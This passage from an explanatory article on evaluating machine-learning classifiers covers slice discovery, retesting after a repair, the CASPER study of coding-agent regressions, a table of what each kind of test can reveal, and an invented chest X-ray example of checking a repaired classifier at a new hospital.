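That count is weak evidence. Xu and colleagues used the same 20,000 portraits to find the slices and to test the repair. Part of a slice's poor result can come from chance in one training run, so some faulty slices would probably improve after any retraining. A gap of one point is also small, because at 90% accuracy the standard error for a slice of 600 portraits is about 1.2 points.

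Another result supports diagnosing a weakness before fixing it. A classifier based on CLIP had low accuracy on portraits of people with yellow hair, which were rare, and adding generated ones raised accuracy on that slice by 5.14 points. Portraits of people with red hair were also rare, but the classifier was not weak on them, and adding more lowered accuracy on that slice by 0.81 points.

### Retesting after a change

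A repair changes the training distribution, which can affect inputs outside the repaired slice. Suppose 5% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, but a developer adds so many new cases that the share in the training data rises to 20%. If the new cases are otherwise typical, a well-fitted classifier will multiply the odds of a collapsed lung by

(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 4.75

for every image. A patient with a true risk of 5% then gets a predicted risk of 20%. The developer can undo this by dividing the odds by 4.75, but first has to notice it.

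Slice results from before a repair describe the old classifier, so after the repair the developer should repeat the ordinary test, recheck every known slice and search for new ones, all on images that were not used in the repair.

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) show that a system can improve on average while getting worse on some slices. They tested coding agents, which are language models that use tools to fix software bugs, on 500 real bugs. Replacing Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Opus raised the share of bugs fixed from 71.4% to 76.8%, but the failure rate rose in 7 of 52 slices. With another model, a new prompt raised the share from 37.8% to 62.4% but made 12 of 60 slices worse.

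Some of these slices may have got worse by chance. One extra failure was enough for a slice to count as worse, and some slices had only five bugs. CASPER also builds slices in which the old version fixed nearly all the bugs or almost none. If the old version fixed every bug in a slice, the new version can only match it or do worse.

CASPER tries to find the worsened slices without repeating every test. It runs the new version on one to four bugs per slice, then uses the results and the agent's logs to rank the slices by how likely they are to have worsened. Muse and colleagues measured how early in the ranking the worsened slices appeared, on a scale where higher is better. After the change from Sonnet to Opus, CASPER scored 0.60 with four bugs per slice and 0.47 with one, compared with 0.41 for a random order.

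Testing four bugs from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs, or 42% of the full test, so the better ranking saves only a moderate amount of work. A random order is also easy to beat. A slice in which the old version fixed nothing can't get worse, so a simple rule could put it last.

A classifier can usually label a whole test set quickly, so its developer can retest all the known slices without ranking them. Ranking would be more useful when the retest needs new labels from experts, who could first label a few images per slice and then concentrate on the slices where the classifier seems to have got worse.

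### What each test can reveal

No single test covers everything that can go wrong, because each depends on a different assumption:

| Test | What it assumes | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Later inputs come from the same distribution | The average error rate, with an error bar | Which kinds of input cause the errors, or a shortcut that always agrees with the label |
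| Subgroup audit | The chosen class contains the weak subgroup, and the sample has enough of its members | Weak subgroups, including combinations of attributes | Weak subgroups outside the class or missing from the sample |
| Slice discovery | The data contain the errors, and an embedding or a description can separate them | Weaknesses that nobody has labelled | Failures on missing kinds of input, or that no weakness remains |
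| Generated or retrieved inputs | The inputs are realistic and their labels are correct | Failures on rare or missing kinds of input | How often those failures occur in use |
| Data from another site | The site resembles the place of use, and its labels mean the same thing | Shortcuts that fail there, and effects of different equipment or patients | Performance at a third site, or after later changes |
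| Monitoring in use | Harmful changes are visible in the inputs, or a random sample gets correct labels soon enough | Changes after release | Failures before the first warning, or, without labels, changes only in the correct answers |

The tests work best together. Slice discovery can suggest a description, a search can find new images that match it, and experts can then record the attribute so that later audits include it.

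### A chest X-ray classifier at a new hospital

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier at one hospital to detect collapsed lungs, and a second hospital wants to use it. (The numbers in this example are invented.) On 10,000 held-out X-rays from the first hospital, the classifier makes 250 errors, an error rate of 2.5%. It misses 60 of the 500 collapsed lungs.

An audit by age, sex and type of scanner finds no clear weakness, because the records have no information on chest drains. The developer then runs a slice discovery method and shows its groups to a radiologist, who notices that one contains many collapsed lungs without a drain. The radiologist labels all 500 cases for the presence of a drain, including those the classifier got right. The classifier missed 5% of the 400 cases with a drain and 40% of the 100 without. The error bar for the second group runs from about 30% to 50%,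 so the weakness is real, though its size is uncertain.

The developer searches the hospital's older X-rays for collapsed lungs without a drain and finds 600. Half go into the training data, and the other half serve as a test. In the 300 test images, the repaired classifier misses 20% of the collapsed lungs, down from 40%. The developer also retests the other groups. If the new rates apply to the original mix of 10,000 X-rays, the numbers of errors are:

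| Group | X-rays | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with a drain | 400 | 20 | 28 |
| Collapsed lung without a drain | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| No collapsed lung | 9,500 | 190 | 285 |
| All | 10,000 | 250 | 333 |

The repair raised the overall error rate from 2.5% to 3.3%, so someone who looked only at the average would reject it. But the classifier now misses half as many untreated patients, while adding 95 more false alarms and 8 more missed cases among patients who already have a drain. Doctors have to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

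At the second hospital, 70% of patients with a collapsed lung have no drain when they are X-rayed. If the error rates within each group stay the same, the repaired classifier should miss

0.3 × 7% + 0.7 × 20% = 16.1%

of the collapsed lungs there. To check this, radiologists label 4,000 random X-rays from the second hospital and find 200 collapsed lungs. The classifier misses 60 of them, or 30%, with an error bar of about 24–36%. The different share of patients with drains can't explain this.

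The radiologists then look through the errors and notice that many of them come from the second hospital's portable X-ray machine, a type the first hospital doesn't use. The classifier missed 35 of the 50 collapsed lungs in images from that machine, but only 25 of the other 150, or 17%, which is close to the prediction. Since the radiologists noticed this pattern only after seeing the errors, they test the classifier on new portable images and confirm the weakness. The second hospital uses the classifier only on images from its other machines until the developer has collected enough portable images for another repair.

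Once the classifier is in use, a monitor that needs no labels may quickly detect the arrival of another new machine. It can't detect a change in what should count as a collapsed lung on an X-ray, so radiologists also label 50 random X-rays a week. At a prevalence of 5%, these include two or three collapsed lungs, so collecting 100 cases takes about 40 weeks. The hospital can find cases faster by following up patients later treated for a collapsed lung, but this misses patients whose collapsed lung nobody noticed.
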